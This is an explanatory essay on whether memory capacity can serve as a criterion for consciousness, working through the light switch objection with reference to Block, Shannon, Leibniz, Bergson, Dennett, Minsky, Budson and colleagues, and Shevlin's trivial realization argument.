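# Memory capacity as a criterion for consciousness, and the light switch objection

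## What is the memory criterion, and what is the light switch objection?

A memory criterion for consciousness is any rule for judging whether a system is conscious, or how conscious it is, by its memory. In the simplest version, any system that keeps a record of its past is conscious. The light switch objection is an argument against such rules. A light switch stays where it was last set, so its position is a record of its past. If keeping a record were enough for consciousness, the switch would be conscious. It surely isn't, so keeping a record is not enough.

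The light switch objection is what philosophers call a reductio, an argument that derives an unacceptable conclusion from a claim. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, discusses similar cases under the heading of "overgeneration". Thermostats persist and databases preserve histories, so anyone who bases consciousness on persistence or feedback must either explain why these things lack a point of view or grant that they have one.

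The argument is only a few lines long, and nearly everything in it turns on what "conscious", "record" and "enough" mean.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, doubted that anyone could define this without circularity, and instead gave examples such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain. He distinguished it from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not make speech a requirement, because he wanted the definition to allow for access-conscious states in chimpanzees.

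Block describes two cases in which experience and access occur separately. In the first, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The second case builds on blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess reliably about some of what is there. Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses, so that the knowledge that there is an X in front of him pops into his thoughts without any visual experience of the X. This patient would have access without experience. Block claimed only that the idea makes sense, not that such patients exist.

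This matters for memory because access is obviously tied to it. If a system loses information at once, it can't use that information as a premise a minute later. The tie between memory and experience is much less obvious, and Block was attacking the fallacy of crediting experience with a function that plainly belongs to access. Somebody who finds a memory criterion attractive should check whether its appeal comes from access or from experience. On the ordinary view, the light switch has neither access nor experience; its position controls a lamp, but it doesn't reason.

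### Stored states and capacity

A stored state is a physical condition of a system that depends on the system's past and can affect what the system does later. This is memory in the broadest sense. The position of a light switch qualifies because it depends on the last flick and determines whether current flows.

Memory capacity measures how many such states a system can tell apart. If a system can be in any of N distinguishable states, its capacity in bits is

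C = log₂ N

A switch has two states, so C = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A byte, the standard unit of computer storage, has 256 states, so C = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The measure goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that a device with two stable positions can store one bit and that N such devices can store N bits. The logarithm is suitable because two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, and each extra switch doubles the number of joint states but adds one bit. The number of states doesn't have to be a power of two. A ten-position digit wheel in a desk calculator, for example, holds about 3.3 bits.

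Memory capacity has two features that cause problems for any theory of consciousness based on it. First, capacity is the most a system could store, so a disk has the same capacity whether it is wiped or full. Second, capacity ignores meaning. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and a bit that records whether a hall light is on counts as much as a bit in someone's memory of a wedding.

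### Two switches

The objection works with either of two devices, and the difference between them is worth having in view.

The ordinary wall switch is a rocker. A spring or a shaped contact holds it in the last position it was pressed into, "on" or "off", so it stores one bit without electronics. However, that bit doesn't affect how the rocker responds to a press. Pressing the top leaves the light on whether or not it was on before. A defender of the memory criterion might object that the rocker only holds its position and never uses that record to determine its response.

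The complaint does not apply to a push-button with a latch. Pressing the button turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on digital circuits uses this device to introduce the idea of state, because a circuit whose output depends only on its present input could not behave this way. The button must be connected to something that stores information about the past, usually a latch, which is a device with two stable states that stays in one until an input changes it.

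The storage element in the lecture consists of two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If the first inverter receives a 0, it outputs a 1. The second receives that 1 and outputs a 0, which feeds back into the first and keeps its output at 1. The loop is just as stable with the values reversed. Small disturbances die away, and the loop holds its value as long as it has power. Additional circuitry lets a press flip the value.

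The whole behaviour of the push-button fits in four rows:

| Stored state before | Input | Stored state after | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | no press | 0 | off |
| 0 (off) | press | 1 | on |
| 1 (on) | no press | 1 | on |
| 1 (on) | press | 0 | off |

If s is the stored state and p is the input (1 for a press, 0 for none), the next state is s ⊕ p, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Starting from "off", the light is on after any odd number of presses and off after any even number. The device therefore keeps very little of its history, since it is in the same state after 3 presses as after 301.

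The table treats each press as a single event. A circuit that checks the button at every clock tick must also track whether the button is still held down, or a long press would flip the light repeatedly. David Tarnoff works through this version in *Another State Diagram Example* and gets four states, which require two bits, but the extra bit does not affect the objection.

Engineers readily use the word "memory" for this button. The slides for MIT's *Sequential Circuits And Finite State Machines* (2023) describe it as having "state", meaning that the device has memory.

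### What psychologists mean by memory

Psychologists use the word differently. As Franklin, Baars and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, point out, computer scientists and neuroscientists mean a physical storage device, while psychologists mean systems whose existence they infer from what people can do. The usual list of human kinds, which draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, runs as follows:

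- Sensory memory keeps the input of a single sense for less than a second.
- Working memory holds a few items for some seconds while a person uses them.
- Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, such as a tenth birthday party, and it typically comes with a feeling of reliving them.
- Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the meanings of words or the fact that Budapest is the capital of Hungary.
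- Procedural memory is skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle.

It is risky for a defender of the criterion to reply only that a switch has no memory in the psychologists' sense. The general definitions in both encyclopedias do refer to an agent whose behaviour changes as a result of its experience, and a switch is hardly an agent. But if "experience" means conscious experience, then under the criterion a system is conscious when it retains traces of having been conscious, which doesn't help anyone find out whether it is conscious.

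Kourken Michaelian's *Opening the doors of memory* describes a dispute about what counts as memory. On the standard broad view, a causal connection with past experience is sufficient. On a narrower view, due to the psychologist Stanley Klein, memory requires a particular kind of consciousness, the awareness of reliving one's own past. Klein's view implies that a light switch has no memory, so the objection does not arise. But it also prevents anyone from using memory as an independent test of consciousness, because they would have to settle whether something is conscious before they could say it has memory. A useful memory criterion needs a definition of memory that an investigator can apply first. The broadest such definition counts any stored state as memory, and by that definition a light switch has memory.

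### Four readings of the criterion

"Consciousness depends on memory" can mean at least four things, and the switch does not bear on them equally.

- The any-storage reading: a system is conscious if it has any stored state at all.
- The threshold reading: a system is conscious if its memory capacity reaches some level T.
- The degree reading: the greater a system's memory capacity, the more conscious it is.
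- The necessity reading: a system is conscious only if it has memory, though memory alone may not be enough.

The objection applies in full to the any-storage reading. The rocker has a stored state, so on this reading it is conscious, and so is a car door with a dent that makes it stick. Someone who holds this reading can give it up or accept the result. Accepting it is less eccentric than it sounds. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a creature blind to every distinction except hot and cold, and suggested that a thermostat could serve as a model of experience that simple. A model of an experience need not have the experience, but someone who takes the suggestion seriously will not grant without argument that the switch is not conscious.

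A single light switch does not refute the threshold reading, because its defender can set the threshold, T, above one bit. A large enough collection of switches is still a problem. By Shannon's measure, a warehouse containing T switches has a capacity of T bits, even if no switch affects any other, but the warehouse is no better a candidate for experience than a single switch. Whether some value of T could still correctly separate conscious systems from unconscious ones depends partly on how much a human brain stores.

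On the degree reading, whether the light switch is conscious depends on how much consciousness goes with very small capacities. Let f(C) be the amount of consciousness that goes with capacity C. If f rises with every added bit and is never negative, then f(1) > f(0) ≥ 0, so the switch, which stores one bit, has a little consciousness. A defender can avoid this by keeping f at zero up to some higher capacity, but that brings the threshold back. Or the defender can restrict the claim to systems that are conscious on other grounds, so that the switch is no longer a counterexample. But then capacity no longer decides which systems are conscious, which is what the criterion was meant to do.

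The objection does not refute the necessity reading, on which consciousness requires memory. A switch is (we assume) a case of memory without consciousness, whereas refuting the necessity reading would take a case of consciousness without memory. The formal version of the objection, in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* (2015), is also directed at claims that some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness.

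*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) clearly adopts the necessity reading, on which a system is conscious of an event only if it records the state of that event. The paper explains blindsight by proposing that the signals that could have produced experience were active but the brain never stored them, so the patient has no basis for reporting that he saw anything. This is a reasonable explanation of why the patient says he saw nothing, but it explains less well why he experienced nothing, because being able to report belongs to access, and in Block's drill example a person seems to experience the noise before noticing it. The inference from "could not report it" to "was not conscious of it" therefore needs separate support.

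The necessity reading is safe, but it rules out almost nothing if it requires only some stored state. Nearly every physical object has stored states in the broad sense. For the reading to exclude anything of interest, its defenders have to say which kind of memory consciousness requires.

### A criterion and a marker

So far we have considered memory as part of what makes a system conscious, or as a condition for consciousness. It might instead be a marker, which here means a feature that is evidence of consciousness without being what consciousness consists in.

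*Consciousness* (2025) recounts how the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti asked what the simplest living thing would be. He listed eight capacities that together suffice for minimal life, including metabolism, information storage and growth. He separately identified a sign that all eight are present, which an experimenter could test for. This was unlimited heredity, the capacity to found lineages that vary in open-ended ways. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) apply the same method to consciousness. They use a distinctive type of learning as the marker, and they do not need to claim that experience consists in learning.

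One switch cannot refute a claim of this kind, any more than one false positive refutes a medical test. But it does suggest how much the evidence is worth. By Bayes' rule, finding that a system has memory multiplies the odds that it is conscious by

P(memory | conscious) / P(memory | not conscious)

A useful marker of consciousness has to be common among conscious systems and rare among others. If "memory" means any stored state, nearly all conscious systems have it, but so do switches, dented doors and most other unconscious things. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so finding memory in a system leaves the odds that it is conscious roughly unchanged.

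Researchers who estimate the probability of consciousness use many markers at once. The Digital Consciousness Model, presented in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), has 206 indicators, which are observable or nearly observable properties that raise or lower the estimate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses 37 and applies them to a thermostat. On a generous reading, the thermostat meets two, for scaling its responses and for a kind of self-regulation, and its estimated probability of consciousness is 0.000. The paper treats this result as a check that the framework passes. It is a fair test of whether the framework agrees with common opinion, but it presupposes that the thermostat is not conscious, so it gives no independent support to the assumption that the switch is not conscious.

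## Who has tied consciousness to memory, and what did they claim?

The idea that a mind needs memory goes back at least to 1671, when Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in his *Theory of Abstract Motion* that every body is a momentary mind, one that lacks recollection. Writers on consciousness have returned to the idea ever since, and have usually required more than a record of the past.

### Leibniz and Bergson

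Leibniz held that when a body has two contrary tendencies to move, they combine at once into a single motion, and the body does not keep the original two. He thought a mind keeps both and can compare them. Because he believed pleasure and pain depend on such a comparison, he concluded that bodies neither think nor sense what they do and undergo.

Leibniz's "recollection" is much narrower than a stored state. A billiard ball has a stored state in the broad sense, because its motion depends on past collisions and affects the next one. Leibniz would still deny it recollection, because its earlier tendencies are lost in the later one. Similarly, once someone turns a wall switch on, it keeps no trace of having been off, so by Leibniz's 1671 standard it would count as a body rather than a mind.

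In the *Monadology* (1714) Leibniz made memory a condition for calling something a "soul". He now held that the world consists of monads, simple substances without parts, and that every monad has perceptions, meaning inner states that represent what lies outside it. Because all monads perceive, he reserved "soul" for those whose perception is more distinct and comes with memory. He thought that in a faint or a dreamless sleep, which a person later can't remember, the soul hardly differs from a bare monad. A dog that runs from a stick because it remembers the pain the stick once caused is well above that level. Since memory is only one of two conditions, the passage supports the necessity reading, on which a soul must have memory but memory alone isn't enough.

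Henri Bergson took up the earlier remark in "Life and Consciousness", a lecture he gave in Birmingham in 1911. He offered no definition of consciousness but picked out what he took to be its most obvious feature, memory. The memory might reach back only a moment, he allowed. But a consciousness that kept nothing of its past would perish and be reborn at every instant, and he thought this was just what people mean by unconsciousness. When Leibniz called matter a momentary mind, Bergson added, he declared it insensible whether he meant to or not. (He did mean to. The same passage of 1671 draws that conclusion outright.)

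Bergson argued that all consciousness is memory. He did not argue the converse, that all memory is consciousness, which is the claim a light switch would refute. He also tied consciousness to anticipation and to choosing between actions, which a switch does not do. He said consciousness is most vivid when a person hesitates between actions, and fades as an action becomes a habit.

Bergson's argument has a gap, even as an argument for necessity. A mind reborn at every instant might have a great many very short experiences, and to rule that out Bergson needs the further premise that experience takes time. The physiologist Charles Richet had asserted this in 1884, in a passage that Rowlatt quotes in *Consciousness and Memory* (2008). Richet would readily agree to any pain, however acute, if it lasted a hundredth of a second and left no reverberation or memory. He wrote that to suffer so briefly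 is not to suffer at all. He may be right, but his willingness doesn't settle the matter, since a person might accept a pain only because it will be over at once and never trouble them again.

### Colour phi and "writing it down"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave memory a more exact role. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he wrote that his theory makes "writing it down" in memory a criterion for consciousness. He held that there is no fact about what a person experienced beyond the effects that contents in the brain have on what the person later does and remembers. His argument starts from a perceptual illusion and does not claim that storing any information at all is enough for consciousness, though the quoted phrase could be read that way out of context.

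If two small spots light up in quick succession a short distance apart, people see a single spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau ran the experiment in 1976. People who are shown a red spot and then a green one report a moving spot that starts red and abruptly turns green about halfway across, an effect called colour phi. They can use a pointer to mark where it changed. The brain has no information that green is coming until green light reaches the eye, yet people report that the spot changed colour before it reached the green spot's location.

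Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne discussed two explanations in a 1992 paper, *Time and the Observer*. They named the first after George Orwell's Ministry of Truth, which rewrites the historical record. On the Orwellian account, the person consciously sees a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, and a fraction of a second later the brain replaces that memory with a false memory of movement. On the Stalinesque account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds the red spot back, waits for the green one, makes up the frames in between, and then sends the edited sequence to consciousness. The person therefore experiences the movement and remembers it correctly.

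The difference between the two is plain over longer periods. Suppose someone tampers with your brain on Monday so that you remember a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, though no such woman was there. You didn't experience her on Sunday but now have a false memory of her, so the revision was Orwellian.

In colour phi, everything happens within a few hundred milliseconds, so it is much harder to tell which account is right. One possible test is to ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. The spots in the original experiment began 200 milliseconds apart, so the Stalinesque account has to delay awareness of the red one by at least that long. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, because deliberate responses already come about as fast as nerves and muscles allow. That result seems to favour the Orwellian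 account, on which the person was conscious of the red spot, pressed, and then forgot. But the Stalinesque theorist can answer that the brain detected the red spot and started the press unconsciously, before the edited version reached awareness.

Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that the two theorists now agree about which contents arise where and when in the brain, and that they predict the same reports and button presses. The subject can't tell which theorist is right either, since a false experience and an instantly falsified memory would feel the same afterwards. The theorists disagree only about where to draw the line between events before experience and events after it, and Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that no such line exists at this scale. They called belief in such a line Cartesian materialism, a remnant of Descartes's view that everything a person is conscious of has to pass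 through the pineal gland.

Their alternative is the Multiple Drafts model. Different parts of the brain settle different features of a scene, such as its colour, shape and motion, at different times. Each part does this once, and the results are not presented again to an inner viewer. The brain continually revises these contents, and what a person reports depends partly on when a question or task draws on them. The order in which brain events occur need not match the order of the events they represent. Dennett and Kinsbourne give the example of a commander in Calcutta in 1815 who hears of the Battle of New Orleans before he hears of the earlier peace treaty. He can still put the two events in the right order because the letters are dated.

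Dennett could give memory such weight because he held that no point in the brain marks the moment a content becomes conscious, so we can only judge whether it is conscious by its effects. His slogan gives a memory criterion only limited support, however. He was asking which of the many contents in a human brain are conscious, and his answer presupposes a creature that reports, remembers and acts on many things. It doesn't follow that an object with only one content, "on" or "off", is conscious because that content has an effect.

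The slogan is somewhat ambiguous even for human beings. In the button experiment, the stationary red spot prompts a button press, but on the Orwellian account it leaves no memory. The spot therefore counts as conscious if conscious contents are those that affect later action, but not if they are those that a person can later recall.

### Is this a theory of experience?

Critics have mostly attacked the step from "nobody can tell" to "there is no fact". The psychologist Max Velmans replied in 1992 that colour phi just shows that the brain takes time to model events before people experience them, which amounts to the Stalinesque account. Most of Dennett's opponents had protested that nobody holds the view he attacks. In *A Defense of Cartesian Materialism* (1999), Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie went further and argued that, properly formulated, it was an attractive hypothesis about how the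 brain produces experience.

Ned Block's alternative, "Cartesian modularism", is roughly the view that phenomenal consciousness belongs to one or more particular brain systems, with no inner viewer required. If that were true, and if researchers could identify those systems, they could in principle check whether the stationary red spot reached them before the revision, and the Orwellian and Stalinesque theorists would be disagreeing about a matter of fact.

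In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators on the 1992 paper, Dennett and Kinsbourne pose a dilemma for anyone who wants a definite line between conscious and unconscious judgements. If each small judgement in the brain is unconscious until some later process takes it up, how long must it wait in case a revision is on its way? If each is conscious by itself, why isn't experience a jumble, or why doesn't the brain contain several selves? These are fair questions, but a believer in modules might well have answers one day, and the dilemma doesn't show that there are none.

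Block's broader complaint, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, was that Dennett never settled what his theory was about. Block argued that "consciousness" is a mongrel notion with several meanings, and that Dennett's claims are false on some of them and banal on others. His main target was Dennett's claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. If "consciousness" means experience, the claim is in his view plainly false, because children don't have to learn from their culture to see, hear and taste. Culture shapes feet too, he remarked, since people who go barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear pointed shoes, but nobody concludes that culture created feet. If "consciousness" means a sophisticated idea of the self, the claim is true but unsurprising, because everyone agrees that people get sophisticated ideas from culture.

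Dennett later described consciousness as "cerebral celebrity", meaning that contents are conscious if they persist and command enough resources to affect memory, behaviour and so on. Block took this to be closest to a theory of access consciousness. That seems right, because a content that a person has "written down" is available for reasoning and report, which is what access means. To make it a theory of phenomenal consciousness as well, Dennett has to deny that there is anything more to explain.

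Dennett more or less denied Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. He accused Block of begging the question by assuming it, and he offered to treat the difference as one of degree. A patient with blindsight can guess between an X and an O, while someone with normal sight sees an orange italic X two inches high on a blue-green background with a smudge on one arm. For Dennett, "phenomenal" adds only that extra richness and availability. Block answered that Dennett would still have to say which degree his claims applied to. Readers who side with Dennett can treat memory as evidence about experience itself, but those who side with Block can accept everything Dennett says about memory and still ask whether a creature with all those effects feels anything.

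### Minsky on records

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents. In the section *Momentary Mental State*, he wrote that consciousness has to do with how people think about the records of their recent thoughts. He thought it therefore concerns the past, contrary to the common belief that it is knowledge of what is going on in one's mind right now. He saw nothing mysterious in a brain that detects its own activity. Most agents have no direct connection to the senses and respond to events elsewhere in the brain. He claimed that the ones that use and alter recent memories are at the root of consciousness.

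He used this to explain several familiar facts. People become less conscious of one thing as they become more conscious of another because they have limited room for good records. Thoughts seem to come one at a time because new records push out old ones. People can't say where their ideas come from because solving a hard problem uses up the short-term memory they would need to record how they solved it. And anyone who tries to inspect a present thought changes the records of it.

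*Losing Track*, a later section of the same book, compares people with computers. When a computer program interrupts one job to do another, it can put a note of the unfinished job on a "stack" and return to it later. Minsky doubted that untrained human minds do anything so methodical, which would explain why people lose track of who did what in "the rat that the cat that the dog worried killed", where each clause interrupts another. Evolution fixed the architecture of the brain long ago, but engineers can give machines better ways "to keep and examine records of their own activities". He concluded that machines are "potentially capable of far more consciousness than we are".

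This is the clearest case of the degree reading in the literature discussed here. But Minsky required that the records be of the machine's own activity and that the machine examine them, so he did not claim that every added bit of storage makes a machine more conscious. He added that a machine with such records would not automatically be able to use them to develop. They might only help it find new ways to fail, since "the easier to change themselves, the easier to wreck themselves". This qualification is about self-improvement and leaves open whether a machine that kept perfect records but did nothing with them would be conscious. His earlier account, on which consciousness lies in thinking about the records, suggests that it would not. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has since argued, on other grounds, that a conscious system must keep learning while it operates.

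A bigger difficulty is that Minsky didn't think "consciousness" referred to a single thing. In *Consciousness*, a 2005 draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he called it a "suitcase word" into which people pack many different processes, and he saw no point in asking what consciousness is. He suggested that people apply the word when a mind is using its most recent memories, working through steps in series, using symbolic or verbal descriptions, and drawing on models of itself, all at the same time. He included memory because any report about oneself takes time to put together. Someone who says "I'm aware that I'm touching my ear" is reacting to signals from other parts of the brain, which have reacted to slightly earlier events.

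Minsky's account of how people come to know and talk about their own minds is quite plausible. It barely addresses whether there is something it is like to be the system, a question he would have distrusted. His claim about machines is therefore best read as a claim about self-knowledge. A machine with excellent records could know far more about how it reached a decision than people know about how they reach theirs, but that wouldn't settle whether it felt anything.

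### Perception as a kind of remembering

The neurologist Budson, the philosopher Richman and the psychologist Kensinger offer the fullest recent theory of this type. In *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), they propose that consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory. Episodic memory is a poor record of the past, because people forget a great deal and remember things that never happened. These flaws matter much less if its function is to recombine past events in order to plan. Someone who remembers finding berries near a cave on one trip and being chased by a bear there on another can foresee what might happen on the next. On this account, people later came to compare several possible futures and to use the same system for problem-solving, abstract thought and language.

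The main argument starts from the claim that consciousness seems too slow to have evolved to control action. A professional baseball player must decide whether to swing within about 125 milliseconds of the pitch. In experiments that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1979, patients felt a tingle only after about 500 milliseconds of stimulation to the brain's touch area.

Other examples concern the order of events. Someone absorbed in thought may notice a clock only after it has finished striking, and still count the strokes. A red disc shown for 40 milliseconds looks red, but if a green disc follows in the same place for another 40 milliseconds, people see one yellow disc. Researchers can also change how a flash looks by sending a magnetic pulse into the visual cortex up to 370 milliseconds after the flash.

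In a 1963 experiment that Dennett made famous, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter gave patients a button and told them that it advanced a slide projector. The button was a dummy, and a signal from electrodes in the patients' motor cortex moved the slides instead. The patients reported that the projector seemed to anticipate them, changing the slide just before they had decided to press.

Budson and colleagues explain all this by suggesting that people don't experience the world directly. They experience a memory of having perceived it, perhaps half a second late, and because it is a memory they naturally place it at the earlier time. Budson and colleagues also suggest that unconscious processes decide and act, and that the conscious decision is a memory of this. Consciousness can still inform later choices. Suppose a dog that once chased you barks as you walk by, and you cross the road.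 Simple conditioning could have produced that response. Conscious memory of the chase helps when the next dog or garden is different enough that the conditioned response doesn't fit.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's paper contains a serious objection to this argument, though it appeared thirty years earlier. The illusions suggest that the brain can revise a content before a person reports it, but they don't show that the experience itself is a memory. On the Orwellian account, the experience comes first and memory then distorts it. On the Stalinesque account, the brain edits the content before the person experiences it, which predicts the same reports without making the experience a kind of remembering. Budson and colleagues also accept the image of a conscious self in an inner theatre that watches memories go by, and say that it leads to no regress because there is only one such self. Dennett and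 Kinsbourne would ask what goes on inside that self, and saying that the regress "stops right there" doesn't answer the question.

The half-second figure is also shaky. It comes from Libet's work on touch, and Budson and colleagues apply it to other senses only on the condition that it generalises. Dennett and Kinsbourne noted that technical criticisms had raised doubts about whether Libet's effects exist. Budson and colleagues grant that random fluctuations in neural activity may explain Libet's related finding that brain activity builds up about 350 milliseconds before people report a decision to move. The theory could still hold with a different number, since it needs only some delay, but much of its persuasiveness comes from the delay.

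Amnesia is an apparent counterexample to the theory. People with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new episodic memories, are still conscious in the ordinary sense. Budson and colleagues reply that these people lose certain aspects of consciousness: the ability to see subtle differences between scenes, to imagine the future and to update their sense of who they are. They also speculate that someone born without any working hippocampus would not have normal consciousness. The theory survives the objection because it counts sensory, working, episodic and semantic memory as one "conscious memory system", to which every region of the cortex contributes, so the loss of one part leaves many others. This breadth makes the theory harder to refute. It also makes the special tie to episodic memory more a claim about how consciousness evolved than about what it requires now.

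The authors argue that all mammals are conscious because all mammals have a neocortex. They think most vertebrates are probably conscious in some rudimentary form, since most have at least a counterpart of the hippocampus and some cortex or similar structure. They don't contest the view that only humans mentally relive their past and imagine their future in the full sense. On their account, a mouse can be conscious with a simpler kind of memory, such as memory for the order of events. The inference rests on anatomy, so any doubt about which brain structures matter also applies to it.

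Published experiments have also challenged the theory. If conscious experience and explicit memory (the kind people can knowingly recall) are parts of one system, as the theory holds, explicit memory should never operate unconsciously. But in 2017, Trübutschek and colleagues found that people could identify a target's location after a delay more often than chance, even when they said they had not seen it. Brain recordings suggested that the brain used different mechanisms for seen and unseen targets. Budson and colleagues answer that "nonconscious working memory" may be the wrong name for this. In a 2021 study by Schneider and colleagues, heavily masked stimuli helped people answer faster, though no more accurately, in a task that normally requires conscious episodic memory. Budson and colleagues reply that people may have been partly conscious of the stimuli, or that the stimuli may have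 engaged the memory system too weakly to form a true episodic memory.

Either reply could be correct. But the authors also remark that unconscious explicit memory would be a contradiction in terms, "unconscious conscious memory". On that definition, the theory isn't useful as a test, because an investigator would have to settle whether a process is conscious before applying it. Stanley Klein's narrow definition of memory has the same problem.

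Rowlatt had made a simpler proposal in 2008, that consciousness is what it is like to have certain short-term memories. Rowlatt matches phenomenal consciousness with the very brief traces left by the senses. In 1740 Segner measured one of these traces by fixing a hot coal to a cartwheel and spinning it until the glow formed a complete circle, which gave a duration of about a tenth of a second. Rowlatt matches access consciousness with working memory, and awareness of one's own thinking with the part of working memory that directs attention. It seems intuitively right to Rowlatt that consciousness needs some such memory. But Rowlatt accepts that logic can't show that the memory is sufficient, because a creature might store sensory traces and learn from them without ever being conscious of them. Identifying consciousness with having these memories is therefore at best a good explanation of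 why the kinds of consciousness and the kinds of memory seem to match.

### What each view adds to storage

None of these authors holds that a stored state is enough for consciousness, and none proposes a number of bits that would be.

| Author | What the system must retain | What it needs besides | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | Earlier states, alongside later ones | Distinct perception | Necessity |
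| Bergson | At least the immediate past | Anticipation and choice | Necessity |
| Dennett | Contents that affect later memory and action | A creature in which many contents compete for such effects | None directly: it sorts contents, not systems |
| Minsky | Records of its own recent activity | The ability to examine them | Degree, for records in use |
| Budson and colleagues | Perceptions and events, in explicit memory | A cortex or something like it | Necessity |
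| Rowlatt | Sensory traces and the contents of working memory | Traces that are accessible to consciousness | Necessity, with sufficiency as a hypothesis |

Budson and colleagues come closest to claiming that memory is sufficient for consciousness. They believe that using the conscious memory system produces experience much as molecular motion produces heat, though they admit they can't explain how. They mean one particular system in animals, and they treat priming and skill learning as memory without consciousness, so their theory rules out the view that storing any information is enough.

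The closest match to that reading comes from an imaginary speaker in Minsky's *Consciousness*, a "Relativist" who declares that everything has some consciousness, an atom a little and a galaxy more. Minsky himself thought that size and complexity aren't enough for consciousness. He observed that a wave breaking on a beach is in some ways more complex than anything in a brain, but nobody wants to conclude that waves think.

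A light switch refutes the claim that all memory is consciousness, but none of these authors made that claim. An objection to Minsky would need a simple device that also examines its own records, and such devices are easy to find. For example, when a database restarts after a crash, it reads its log of recent operations to determine which changes to complete and which to undo.

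## Is the light switch objection a good argument?

A database that reads its own log after a crash is a problem for Minsky in the same way that a light switch is a problem for the any-storage reading. Each is what the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls a trivial realisation, a very simple system that has everything a theory counts as enough for consciousness. In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, he builds a general argument from such cases:

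1. According to theory T, any system that implements mechanism M is conscious.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that implements M.
3. S is not conscious.

It follows that M is not sufficient for consciousness and that T is false.

Shevlin had in mind theories that identify consciousness with one cognitive process. According to global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. The theory doesn't require anything with a workspace to be intelligent or to have drives, so Shevlin suspected that a programmer could build a workspace and nothing else. He didn't build one himself, but asked whether we should conclude that the theory is false if a trivial implementation turned out to be possible.

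Let M be having a stored state, and let S be a wall switch. Premise 1 is then the any-storage reading. Premise 2 is true of ordinary wall switches, so the argument doesn't need a hypothetical "if". Almost everyone believes premise 3, though nobody knows how to check it. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 has to reject the any-storage reading.

That result is fairly narrow, since a more demanding criterion requires a new counterexample, as Minsky's did. The strength of the objection therefore depends a lot on whether critics can always find one.

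### Coke machines and small networks

Two older arguments suggest that they often can. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* accused functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it credits mental states to things that have none. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. In a toy version, pain is the state that skin damage causes and that causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow.

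Block illustrated the simplest kind of functionalism with a machine that has two internal states and sells Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a nickel (five cents) produces nothing and moves the machine to the second. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke and moves the machine back to the first. A dime buys a Coke in the first state, and a Coke and a nickel in change in the second. The machine therefore stores one bit, whether a nickel is already in, and like the push-button it uses that bit to determine its response. Block said that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine wants anything, even though one could label its states "wants a dime" and "wants a nickel". Functionalists make the analogous claim only about systems with a far longer table of states.

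Block also thought it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states that fit the toy definition of pain, and that this machine would feel no pain. Functionalists can answer that this definition was too crude, so Block imagined a robot whose machine table can be as long as needed. The robot has a body like yours, but its head contains little men instead of a brain. Each man has one simple job. For instance, when the card on a bulletin board shows "G" and a certain light comes on, one man presses a button and changes the card to "M". Together they carry out a table that describes you, and the robot behaves as you would. The robot's entire memory of its past consists of which card is on the board. Block called such robots a prima facie embarrassment for every version of functionalism.

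A theorist can exclude the robot by requiring something more like a human brain, but may then exclude creatures that do have minds. Block called this fault "chauvinism" and argued that every version of functionalism either excludes some things that have minds or includes some that don't. A memory criterion runs the same risks. Counting any stored state as memory would make light switches conscious, while counting only memories formed by a hippocampus would make octopuses, which have no hippocampus, unconscious by definition.

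Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner made a similar complaint about models of the brain in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). For each model they considered, they described a network of a few neurons that satisfies the model but that nobody would want to call conscious. If recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to where they came from, is enough for consciousness, then two neurons connected to each other are conscious. This circuit closely resembles the latch's loop of two inverters. Other models require a network to settle into a stable state in which neurons and their inputs reinforce one another. That takes three competing neurons, three input neurons and perhaps a seventh to regulate them. By the standards of those models, the seven neurons can learn and have a working memory, so requiring working memory instead of mere storage won't help the defender of a memory criterion.

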